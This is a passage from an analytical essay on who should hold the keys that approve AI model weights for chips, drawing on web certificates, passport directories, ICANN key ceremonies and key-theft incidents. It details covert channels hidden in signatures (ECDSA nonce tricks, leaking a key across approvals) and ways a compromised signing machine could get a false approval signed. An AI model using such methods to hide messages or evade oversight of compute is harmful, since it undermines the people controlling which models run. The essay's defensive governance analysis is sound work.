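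### Kazakhstan, Russia and the EU's Article 45

Governments have already tried to become signers on the web. In 2015 Kazakhstan asked Mozilla to add a state root certificate to Firefox's trust anchors. A Mozilla spokesperson told CPJ, a press-freedom organisation, that Mozilla refused because the certificate lacked the required audits and there was evidence that it served to intercept traffic. The government then tried to make citizens install the certificate themselves, but Mozilla says the attempt failed after organisations took legal action.

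In July 2019 Kazakh internet providers began telling customers that they had to install a government certificate. According to Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* (2019), the providers did not mention that the certificate allowed interception, which affected about three dozen social media and communications sites. The scheme exploited the fact that browsers normally trust any certificate a computer's owner installs, so that companies can inspect traffic on their own networks. Google said in *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) that nobody should use this feature to intercept traffic on the public internet.

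*Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) measured the interception, and its findings supported the decision by Firefox and Chrome to block the certificate in August 2019. Apple blocked it too. Kazakhstan had already halted the programme, but it called the pilot a success and said the programme might return, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020. Firefox rejected the new certificate even on computers whose owners had installed it, as Mozilla explained in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* (2020).

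The browser makers could overrule Kazakhstan because they did not depend on its government or its market. A chip maker could probably refuse to install a small state's approval key for the same reason, but would find it much harder to refuse the United States or China.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions led several Western certificate authorities (CAs), including DigiCert, to stop issuing or renewing certificates for Russian customers. In March the digital ministry set up a state CA that gave Russian organisations free replacements. The main Western browsers never added its root certificate, though Russia's Yandex Browser did. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, later moved its websites to the state's certificates and told customers to install the root or use a Russian browser. The sanctions pushed some Russians towards trusting a root that their government controlled and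 could in principle use to sign a false certificate for any site.

A state that lost its approvals for AI models would have the same incentive as Russia to set up its own signer, but would find it harder. A bank customer can install a root certificate in minutes, whereas a new trust anchor in a chip needs firmware signed by the manufacturer. The state could turn to a manufacturer in a friendlier country, or to chips with no approval check.

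The third case is a dispute over the EU's eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identity and signatures and which lawmakers revised in 2024. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which come from CAs that member states supervise, and to display the owner's identity. Several hundred researchers objected in an open letter in November 2023. They feared that a government could use a CA under its supervision to intercept traffic anywhere in the EU, and that browser makers would be barred from removing that CA or demanding stricter checks than the law required.

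Supporters saw the certificates as a way for people to learn who runs a website. The final text addresses some of the criticism. Under one recital, browser makers stay free to protect encryption and check domain names as they see fit. Article 45a lets them take precautions against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. They must report those concerns to the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the CA's status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

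The DigiNotar case would probably have met Article 45a's test for precautions. But the Dutch regulator acted against the company 16 days after Microsoft did, and in the meantime the Dutch government was asking browser makers for leniency. A signer's home state is a poor judge of whether other countries should keep trusting the signer, because it has the most to lose if they stop. A treaty on model approvals that copied Article 45a would leave that decision to the home state.

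### Separate lists and mutual recognition

Suppose thirty states each sign approvals. Under separate national lists, a chip in France would accept only the French signature. Under full mutual recognition, it would accept any of the thirty, so a developer refused by France could apply elsewhere until one state agreed. Some governments would be tempted to approve the weights to attract data centres or to help a domestic company.

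Honest mistakes would add up too. If each of 30 states had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one state approved it would be 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 per cent. States would probably share tests and so make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, but never below the error rate of the least careful state.

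The risk of key theft grows with the number of signers, as it does for the web's CAs, and one badly protected key can account for most of it. If 29 states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of losing control of their key in a given year, and a thirtieth has a 20 per cent chance, then a chip that trusts all thirty has a 1 − (0.995^29 × 0.8), or about 31 per cent, chance of trusting a lost key that year. If France, one of the 29, spent ten times as much on protecting its key, that figure would barely change.

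Separate national lists avoid this, but a developer would have to apply to each one, as with separate vendor lists. Small states might struggle to evaluate advanced models, and any state could delay a foreign model to protect a local one. National lists would also control only where a model runs. A French company could use a model that France had not approved by sending requests to a data centre in a country that had, so France would still need market access laws like the EU's.

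As a compromise, states could share evaluations but not signatures. When another state approved a model, the French regulator would receive that state's test results, check that they concerned the same hash, and decide whether to sign with the French key. That could take days rather than months. But a busy office might sign whatever its partners sent, which would amount to mutual recognition with an added administrative step.

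Recognition within a small group looks more defensible than recognition among all thirty. Five careful states with the same 0.5 per cent risk would together expose a chip to about 2.5 per cent a year. Each would need the right to stop accepting another member's signature immediately, without that member's consent. The group could also require several members to sign each approval, so that a single lenient government or stolen key could not let a model through.

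## An international body as signer

Even a careful group of five co-signing states would leave most countries with no say over which models their chips accept. An international body could give them a say. It could evaluate models and decide which may run, hold the key that makes approvals valid, or only publish its members' keys and approvals so that everyone works from the same copy.

The same body need not judge, sign and publish. A panel of scientists could judge models and leave the signing to national regulators. A key holder could sign whatever its members voted for without judging the models itself. A publisher needs neither evaluators nor a key that chips trust. Draft AI treaties deal mostly with judging, while the international bodies that already work with keys mostly publish.

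### Keys in the treaty proposals

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, which could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the text one example of such an agreement.

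The draft regulates training far more than running finished models. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing before it starts. Inspectors check this approval, and no chip does. The technical body keeps a whitelist of training techniques, not of weights.

One clause mentions mechanisms that would let the council disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify compliance. A chip would have to confirm that the command came from the council, which in practice means checking a signature, so the clause would require a signing key. Articles II to VII, which set up the institutions and the controls on training and chips, do not name a holder for that key. Since the council acts by consensus, neither country could disable the other's chips unless the other agreed, so the power would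 mostly threaten third countries.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has a 15-seat council that decides most things by majority. Under this draft, a training run is approved if the agency does not answer the request within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs more time. Requiring signatures would reverse that default, because chips would reject the weights until the agency signed them.

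*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of keys. It proposes giving each chip a budget of computation. When the budget ran out, the chip's owner would need a new licence from a national regulator or treaty body. The paper also describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt weights during training and an oversight body releases the decryption key once it has assessed the risks. Several parties might have to authorise the release together. The proposed governing body would also oversee firmware updates, which matters most because firmware can override any other rule. The discussion of licensing warns of forged licences and calls for secure key management, but it does not say how the authority should guard its key or which members could use it.

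Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models an International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set standards and monitor compliance, while national regulators would decide whether companies could release a model. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had found them compliant. Belfield also discusses chips that stop working unless a "counterparty", whom he does not name, regularly renews a signed certificate.

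Evaluating models jointly is hard even without the signing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that rival countries would need to be sure that evaluators had the right model and that neither side could steal the other's secrets. Protected regions on chips could help, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

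### The directory behind electronic passports

An electronic passport contains a chip with data signed by the issuing country. To check the signature, a border officer's reader needs an authentic copy of that country's top-level certificate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, has offered a shared Public Key Directory since 2007, and it had 110 participants in June, according to ICAO (2026). If 110 issuers exchanged certificates in pairs instead, they would need 5,995 exchanges.

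ICAO cannot sign passports. Each country keeps its own signing key and sends ICAO its certificate through diplomatic channels. ICAO signs only the combined list, using a key that the UN's own certificate authority certifies. The version of 24 September 2026 held 597 certificates. Changing the contractor that runs the system also has little effect. Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) announced that the German company had handed the directory to Netrust after a decade, and no country had to change its passports.

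Any country can refuse to take part, and participants can refuse to trust one another's certificates, since ICAO tells users of the list to set their own trust policies. According to ICAO, a 15-member board, which in 2026 includes China and the United States, oversees the directory and has a procedure for operational complaints. If two countries disagree about whether a passport is genuine, the country checking it at the border decides.

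Participation is also cheap. ICAO's *PKD Fee Schedule* (2026) sets a registration fee of $15,900. ICAO's own costs for the year are $771,400, or about $7,200 for each of the 107 participants who share them. The contractor also charges a fee.

A similar directory could carry national regulators' approval keys. Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport* describes Nigeria's connection to the ICAO directory as a step towards fixing authentication problems that some of its citizens had faced. When a passport reader lacks a certificate, an officer can still examine the passport and question the traveller, but a chip without the right key would not load the model.

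ICAO's signature has limited power because each country decides what to do with the list. If chips instead automatically accepted approvals from every regulator on a list, anyone who could sign the list could add a false regulator and have it approve anything. The publisher's key would then be more powerful than any regulator's. To limit the publisher's power, each national regulator would have to check a new list before its country's chips used it.

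### ICANN and the end of American oversight

ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, holds a key that much of the internet depends on. The root zone is a file that tells computers where to find the servers for .com, .fr and every other top-level domain. Verisign, an American company, signs the file's contents with a second key, which ICANN certifies with its own. Software that checks these signatures uses ICANN's public key as its trust anchor.

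Until 2016 the US Commerce Department had to authorise changes to the file. It had planned to give up this role by September 2000. In March 2014 it announced that it would do so, provided that no government-led or intergovernmental organisation took its place. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016, the day after a federal judge in Texas rejected a request from four states to stop the handover. The technical arrangements barely changed, since ICANN and Verisign kept their keys, but no government could veto an entry any longer.

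ICANN can refuse requests, even from governments. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's top-level domains, and ICANN answered on 2 March that it had no power to impose sanctions and that its job was to keep the internet working. People who think ICANN has broken its own rules can go to an independent review panel, whose decisions bind ICANN. Its community, made up of groups of companies, technical experts, users and governments, can also remove its board.

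American courts still have jurisdiction over ICANN. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran asked them to seize Iran's domain, .ir. An appeals court ruled for ICANN in August 2016, largely because a seizure would harm others who rely on the domain name system.

ICANN also avoids having to decide what counts as a country, the most contentious part of its job, by taking its country codes from a list kept by an outside standards organisation. A body that signs weights could not defer to one in the same way, because its members would disagree about whether a model is safe enough to run.

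### Test-ban monitoring and Russia's silent stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs the treaty's worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles.

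A state that had tested a bomb would have good reason to alter the data from monitoring stations on its territory. The stations therefore sign their data at source, as *Putting the CTBT into practice* explains. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on the design in the 1990s. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos advised signing both the stations' data and the commands sent to them.

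Each station has its own private key, and the host country's staff often do the practical work. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes an April 2026 course where station operators learned to generate keys, request certificates and install them. The signatures therefore protect the data best after it leaves the station. A host that tampered with the equipment before signing could still produce false data with a valid signature, so Draelos also recommended tamper protection for the sensors.

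A host can also stop sending data. In August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity did so days after an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site released radiation. A Russian deputy foreign minister said supplying the data was voluntary. Signatures could not help because there was no data to sign. The CTBTO gives the data to its members, who judge for themselves whether a country has tested a weapon. If the treaty entered into force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council could order an inspection.

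### Gustavus Simmons and messages hidden in signatures

The design drew on an older problem that Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed placing sensors on each other's territory to detect underground nuclear tests. The monitoring state had to know that the host had not forged or altered the readings, but the host would not accept encrypted messages because it needed to be sure that they contained only readings.

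A public-key signature meets both demands fairly well. The sensor sends its readings unencrypted, with a signature that the host can check but not forge. But third parties, such as other governments, can't be sure that a signed reading is genuine. If the monitoring state built the sensor, it may have kept a copy of the private key and could fabricate evidence of a test. The host could also claim that a genuine record of a test was forged this way. In *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), Simmons solved this by having each party contribute its own authentication device. Nobody could then forge a reading unless all the parties colluded, and each party had to trust only its own device.

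By then Simmons had found that a host could not be sure a signed message was harmless just by inspecting it, as he recounts in *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998). In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Soviet signatures would authenticate the reports. Simmons realised that the signatures could also carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024, and knowing which silos held missiles would let the Soviet Union target them.

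Gustavus Simmons used the term "subliminal channel" for a way of hiding messages in signatures. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984) illustrates it with two accomplices in separate cells. A warden agrees to carry their messages if he can read them. They sign each message so that he cannot alter it undetected, and they hide their escape plan in the signatures.

The trick works because many signature schemes mix a fresh random number into each signature, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. In ECDSA, a common scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer picks a random number k, computes r from it, and then computes

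s = (h + r·x) / k (mod n)

where h is the hash of the message, x is the private key and n is a fixed, public number. Someone who knows x can rearrange this to get k = (h + r·x) / s. If the signer used a secret message in place of the random k, an accomplice who has the private key can read up to 256 hidden bits from one signature. To everyone else, the signature looks normal and passes every check.

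An accomplice without the private key can still receive a few bits. The signer and the accomplice agree on a secret password, and the signer signs the same approval repeatedly until the hash of the password and signature together starts with the bits to send. Sending 20 bits takes about a million attempts, or 21 seconds for a processor core that makes 50,000 signatures a second.

This matters for approvals because they would cross borders and enter buildings that their owners have tried to isolate. A Chinese military data centre that ran only approved weights would have to keep accepting signed files from the international body. Twenty hidden bits in those files could make sabotaged firmware shut the chips down on a chosen day. A chip's signed reports about what it is running could also leak information out of the data centre.

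The signing machine could leak its own key. If the company that built it had rigged it to hide 20 bits of the 256-bit key in each approval, anyone who knew the password could recover the whole key from 13 approvals in a public log. At 20 approvals a week, the log would contain enough approvals within four working days.

The best defence is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, as the older standard format for RSA signatures does, because the signer then has no way to hide information in the signature. The approval itself would need the same treatment. An official could hide information in a freely chosen serial number or expiry date, so serial numbers should run in sequence and expiry dates should follow a fixed rule. An official could also hide information in the random number that protects a secret approval in a public log, unless several members generate that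 number together.

### One list, and who could enforce it

The main attraction of an international signer is that developers would apply once and every chip would follow the same list. Countries such as Canada and France would not depend on Washington's goodwill, as they did in June 2026. The body would also have only one key to protect, so a careless member state could not endanger the rest by losing its own. But a stolen key or a mistaken approval would affect chips everywhere, and no other signer could take over.

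An international body would probably be slow. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model inspection rules thirteen years after its founding. ICAO updates its passport list every three months. If a signing council met that often, a finished model would wait six weeks on average just for the next meeting. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately for 30 days before the council must agree. A similar power to withdraw approvals would help in an emergency, but on a council of two, the developer's home government could restore the approval a month later.

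If approvals lasted six months and every renewal needed the consent of both the United States and China, either could use its veto to shut down all the other's approved models within six months. The threat of retaliation might prevent this, but both governments would still have a reason to keep some chips outside the system. The 15-seat council avoids a single veto, but a government that wanted a lenient decision for its own company would need to win over only seven other members.

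Money and location give some members more influence too. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the council's members would pay the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would both fund and direct the body. The government of the country where the body kept its key could cut the power, search the building or arrest the staff, unless it respected the immunities that international organisations usually receive. Even if the key were in a neutral country, an export order like Lutnick's could bar the body's foreign staff from testing American models in the United States.

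An international body would also have to rely on chip makers to install its trust anchor, and on their governments to allow it. Scher and colleagues point out that most AI chips come from Taiwan, which would probably take part through a special arrangement like the one under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. If the United States left the treaty, it could order NVIDIA to sign firmware with a different anchor, and American data centres could stop using the international list at their next update.

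Governments seem most likely to hand over the job of publishing, since China and the United States already share a directory for passports. A similar directory for models would show everyone which regulator had signed what, including when a country approved a model that others had refused. Countries would still have to agree on which models to approve. A body with its own signing key would need much more trust, and its members would probably insist that it could not use the key without them.

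## Protecting a signing key

A private key can be as short as 32 bytes, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so the owner may learn of the theft only when someone finds a signature the owner never made. Whoever signs approvals, whether a chip maker, a ministry or a council of states, has to use the key for years without letting anyone read it.

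### The life of a key

Serious signers generate and keep their keys in a hardware security module (HSM). The module generates the key pair from random physical noise and exports only the public key, and no ordinary command will make it reveal the private key. Generating the key on a laptop and loading it into the module afterwards would be easier, but the laptop might keep a copy, and nobody could later prove that it hadn't.

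FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, grades this protection at four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-quality parts, and a program on a normal server can meet it. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. A Level 3 module must also respond to tampering, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case, and must identify each operator individually. A Level 4 module must detect intrusion from any direction and protect itself if the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. A signer of approvals would probably want at least Level 3.

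All four levels concern theft of the key, and none checks whether a signing request is legitimate, so a Level 4 module will sign a false approval if the request arrives through the right channel. DigiNotar's module signed illegitimate requests because staff had left its keys active. The remedy is to activate a key only for each signing session, which limits the time in which an intruder can misuse it to, say, twenty minutes a month.

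The owner also needs a backup of the key. If the only HSM fails, the chips will still trust a key that nobody can use, and no new model can be approved until every chip has a new trust anchor. The usual method is to encrypt the key inside the HSM, store the encrypted copy elsewhere, and divide the means of decrypting it among several people. Every copy needs as much protection as the original. At the end of the key's life, the owner has to erase the original and every copy, along with any cards that could restore one.

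### Offline roots and working keys

Large signers usually keep their most important key, the root key, in a module with no network connection. They use it only to certify the working keys for daily use, which last for months or a year. If someone steals a working key, the signer can certify a replacement, but devices still have to learn that the stolen key is no longer valid. Devices that check expiry dates will reject it when its certificate expires, if not sooner.

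A web CA has to keep its working keys online because customers expect certificates within seconds at any hour. A signer that approves a few dozen models a year could keep its working key offline in a safe, like its root key. Separate root and working keys would still be worth having, since a trust anchor inside a chip is much harder to replace than a certificate.

Some approvals need signing too often for the key to be kept offline. Petrie and Aarne discuss modified firmware that would make accelerators stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorised them. If a million chips each needed a new authorisation every month, the signer would have to produce 12 million signatures a year, or one every 2.6 seconds, so its key would have to be online. That key should therefore be separate from the one used to approve weights, and chips should refuse any approval of weights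 signed with it.

### ICANN's key ceremonies

One well-documented offline key is the one ICANN uses to certify Verisign's working keys for the internet's root zone. About four times a year, ICANN takes it out of storage for a ceremony in either Culpeper, Virginia, or El Segundo, California. Both sites hold the key, so a fire at one would not destroy the only copy.

Verisign prepares the request beforehand and sends it to IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the request divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, each with its own signature. Neighbouring signatures overlap by at least five days, so each lasts at least 15 days. One ceremony can therefore cover a whole quarter without giving Verisign an authorisation that lasts for years.

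The HSMs are in a locked room behind several doors, and everyone who enters is logged and filmed. *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter et al., 2010) describes one safe for the HSMs and another for deposit boxes that hold the credentials to activate them. Different people know the two combinations. The boxes belong to crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet community and do not work for ICANN. Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony* adds that each box needs two keys, one of which the ceremony administrator holds. The officers then take out their smartcards, and any three of the seven cards activate the HSM.

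IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven trusted people from four roles: an administrator, an internal witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backup, and restoring the signing key takes five of them. IANA says that if 5 per cent of trusted people were dishonest, the chance of a group being able to misuse the key would be below one in a million.

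The arithmetic is correct. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, and two people can fill each of the four jobs other than crypto officer. The chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.75 per cent. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38 per cent. Multiplying 0.0975^4 by 0.0038 gives roughly one in three million. But this assumes that people turn dishonest independently, and an employer or a government can put pressure on several of them at once. The officers give the most protection against such pressure, because they live in different countries and ICANN does not pay their salaries.

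ICANN also lets outsiders watch its key ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* describes the ceremony as a public event, with a draft script that anyone can read in advance, a live broadcast and a recording. A few observers can attend in person. The Internet Society's *25th DNS Root Key Ceremony* (2016) describes one who took home a disc of the signing software that ICANN had just replaced, computed its hash on his own computer, and found that it matched the hash in the record of a ceremony years earlier. At the most recent ceremony, in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, ICANN signed the working key for the first quarter of 2027 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 63*).

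The public list in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* also covers the creation, copying and deletion of keys. Staff generated a new root key in April 2024 and imported it at the other site in July. In a schedule from DNS-OARC, an association of domain name system operators, the new key starts signing on 11 October 2026, thirty months after its creation. IANA plans to delete the old key in April 2027. When it deleted the key before that in 2019, it destroyed HSMs at both sites in the same ceremonies.

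### What changed in 2020

Small problems can delay the ceremony. In early 2020 a safe would not open, which caused the first delay in ten years. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock.

The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the crypto officers from travelling. The industry news site Domain Incite reported that the officers for El Segundo lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. Four of them mailed their keys to ICANN. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) explains that staff in the Los Angeles area each held credentials that the volunteers normally kept. Only seven people were on site, and the volunteers watched remotely.

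ICANN moved the April 2020 ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and signed nine months of material instead of three. It held back the later signatures and sent them to Verisign each quarter, roughly on the normal schedule (ICANN, *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign*, 2020). The next ceremony was not until February 2021 and again covered nine months.

Under the contingency plan preserved in The Mail Archive (2020), ICANN would drill open the deposit boxes if the officers could not send their keys. The building's operator could evidently always get at the cards by force. The officers' locks ensure that nobody can do so secretly, because a drilled lock is obvious and the cameras would record the drilling.

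For ICANN that was probably good enough, since its board had approved the plan and the public could watch. A signer whose members distrust one another could not accept it so easily. If American staff had held every card during a crisis, China would have had to rely on a video stream that the same staff controlled. Such a signer could ask its members to station their card holders within driving distance, or split the key so that no single building contains all of it.

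### Retire keys on time and limit what they can sign

In May 2023 hackers began reading email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to study major incidents.

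When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a signed statement that this person may open this mailbox. The mail servers check the signature much as a chip would check an approval. Hackers with a stolen signing key could sign their own tokens, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft should have retired one of its signing keys for consumer accounts in March 2021. It replaced these keys by hand, and stopped altogether after a replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021. The responsible teams got no automatic alert that an old key was still active. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up such an alert.

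The key was also meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one list without properly updating the software that many applications used to check tokens. That software did not distinguish between the two kinds of key, so the enterprise mail system accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. An approval system could easily fail the same way. If a chip trusts one key for approvals and another for revocation lists, its firmware has to accept each key's signature only on its own kind of statement. Otherwise, an attacker who obtains the less protected key can forge both.

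When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how hackers had got its signing key, despite investigating 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. But it had found no dump containing the key, and it took six months to correct the statement publicly. The Board considers a theft by unknown means far more serious than an explained one, because the owner can't tell whether the weakness still exists. It recommends that cloud companies log all access to private keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

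The theft was discovered only because the State Department had paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed mail logs. Its staff noticed unusual access on 15 June, and the next day a rule they had written for those logs, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. Microsoft did not check tokens against a record of those it had issued, although Google had built a system that did. The equivalent for approvals is a chip that rejects any approval missing from the signer's published record.

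The review advises keeping keys in isolated systems such as HSMs, but accepts that traditional HSMs may not cope with some cloud workloads. That limitation does not apply to a signer that issues a few dozen approvals a year.

### Keep test keys out of finished products

Every PC with Secure Boot has a platform key, and whoever holds its private half can change the list of keys that the PC trusts at start-up. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies basic firmware to many PC makers, gave its customers platform keys for testing. Some had "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. The PC makers were supposed to replace them with their own keys, but many did not.

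In July 2024, the firmware security company Binarly disclosed in *PKFail* (2024) that hundreds of products used a test key from AMI and that the private half of one such key had leaked. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) puts the number of products with untrusted test keys at 813. According to Candid.Technology, more than 10 per cent of the firmware images in Binarly's collection from the previous decade contained an untrusted key. The earliest affected image dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024.

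These keys broke the rules of custody from the start, because a PC maker can't vouch for a key that another company generated and handed to many customers, however well the PC maker guards its own copy. The warning in the name had no effect, because only people could act on it and no step in manufacturing checked for it. Owners then had to make the repair. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, told them to install updated firmware and pointed them to a tool for replacing the key.

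The engineers who develop an approval check will need test approvals, signed with a test key that many people can use. If a production chip accepted that key, the chip's owner could run anything and would have no reason to install an update that fixed this. The factory could refuse to finish any chip whose trust anchor appears on a list of test keys. A regulator could also buy chips on the open market and try to load a model signed with the test key.

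### Check who is asking for the signature

Criminals can also get signatures by applying for them. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that obtained more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's software-signing service. The group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the service's checks. From at least May 2025 it sold signatures for thousands of dollars to other criminals, who used them to disguise malware as programs such as Microsoft Teams. Some of the attacks ended in ransomware. Microsoft shut down the group's website in May 2026 and revoked the certificates.

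The account describes no theft of a key, and each certificate lasted only 72 hours. Short lifetimes defend well against theft, since a stolen key soon becomes useless. They did little here because the group could apply again whenever a certificate expired.

The certificate company DigiCert had a related failure in April 2026, when an attacker posing as a customer sent infected files through its support chat. Security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth compromised a support analyst's computer, according to the training organisation SANS. SecurityWeek reports that analysts could look inside customers' accounts, where the attacker found codes for certificate orders that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Anyone with the code for an approved order could collect the certificate. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it explicitly linked to the attacker.

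In both cases, the weak point was how requests were authorised. An authority that signs approvals can check its applicants much more thoroughly than a service with thousands of customers can. With forty applications a year, an official could visit each developer and confirm every request by calling a number already on file. The authority should never treat possession of a code as proof that someone is entitled to an approval.

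### A ceremony for approving weights

Suppose an authority approves 40 models a year and does not sign fine-tuned versions separately. It could hold a signing ceremony every two weeks and sign one or two approvals each time. After evaluation, a model would wait a week on average for its approval to be signed. If each ceremony took seven people half a day, that would be about 90 person-days a year, which is probably little compared with the work of evaluating the models. Staff would take the root key out of its safe once a year to certify the next working key.

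The harder task is to make sure that the people in the room know what they are signing. The hash appears on the screen as 64 letters and digits, and nobody can tell by looking whether it stands for the model the evaluators tested, an earlier version or something else entirely. ICANN's witnesses face an easier version of this problem, because Verisign knows which working keys it generated. For weights, the witnesses need evidence for every step from the evaluators' servers to the screen:

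| When | Check | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The weights arrive | Two teams compute the manifest separately, using different software on separate networks | A faulty or compromised hashing program |
| During evaluation | The test servers load the model only if it matches that manifest | A developer who submits one model for testing and another for signing |
| A week before signing | The authority sends out the full approval, and the developer confirms that its own copy of the weights gives the same hash | The wrong version or a corrupted copy |
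| Before activating the key | Witnesses compare the hash of the signing software with the published one | Altered software |
| Before signing | Each witness compares the screen with a paper copy that never passed through the signing machine | A substituted approval |
| After signing | A second machine verifies the signature, and witnesses check how many signatures the HSM has made | A signature on a different approval, or an extra one |

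The check during evaluation is the easiest to neglect. A developer that guards its weights closely may prefer evaluators to test the model on the developer's own servers. The evaluators then see only the model's answers, which don't show which file produced them. Even if every later step went perfectly, the authority would be signing a hash on the developer's word. The authority should require the evaluation to run on its own machines, or on developer machines whose chips can prove what they have loaded, so that it can confirm the tested copy matches the hashed one.

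Witnesses also have to compare the whole hash, because most people check only the first and last few characters. An attacker could match the first four and last four in about 2^32, or 4.3 billion, attempts by repeatedly changing a few bytes in a small configuration file, which would take a graphics card minutes. Matching all 256 bits is infeasible. One witness could read the hash aloud in sixteen groups of four characters while the others follow on paper, which takes a minute or two.

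Even then, a compromised signing computer could display the right text and send the HSM the hash of a different one, since the HSM usually receives only the hash of the approval. Verifying the signature on a second machine would expose this, but by then the HSM would have signed a false approval. The witnesses should therefore keep every disc and memory stick in the room until the verification has succeeded, and destroy them all if it fails.

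A more careful attacker would have the computer request two signatures, the expected one and a false one. The expected signature would pass every test. The false one could be detected only through the HSM, so the authority should choose a module that counts its signatures and keeps the count when switched off. The witnesses would record the count at the end of each session and check it at the start of the next, which would also expose any use of the key between sessions.

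The authority will sometimes need to sign quickly, for instance after a developer repairs a safeguard in an approved package. It could call an extra ceremony at a day's notice if enough card holders lived nearby. For routine renewals, it could do what ICANN did in 2020 and sign the next six months in advance, then lock the signatures in a safe. Somebody who stole them could keep an existing model running after the authority had decided to let its approval lapse, but could not get a new model approved.

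## Sharing signing power among several parties

A signing ceremony protects a key against a few dishonest employees, but gives little protection against their employer. At ICANN, the card holders are outsiders, but each HSM contains the complete key and ICANN's staff run the ceremony. If five governments wanted to approve models together, none would want another to hold the complete key. They could adopt a k-of-n rule, under which an approval counts only if at least k of n named parties, called approvers, sign it.

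A chip can enforce this rule by storing every approver's public key and counting the valid signatures. Alternatively, the approvers can divide one private key among themselves, so that k of them must cooperate to produce a single signature. The chip then stores only one public key.

### Counting signatures on the chip

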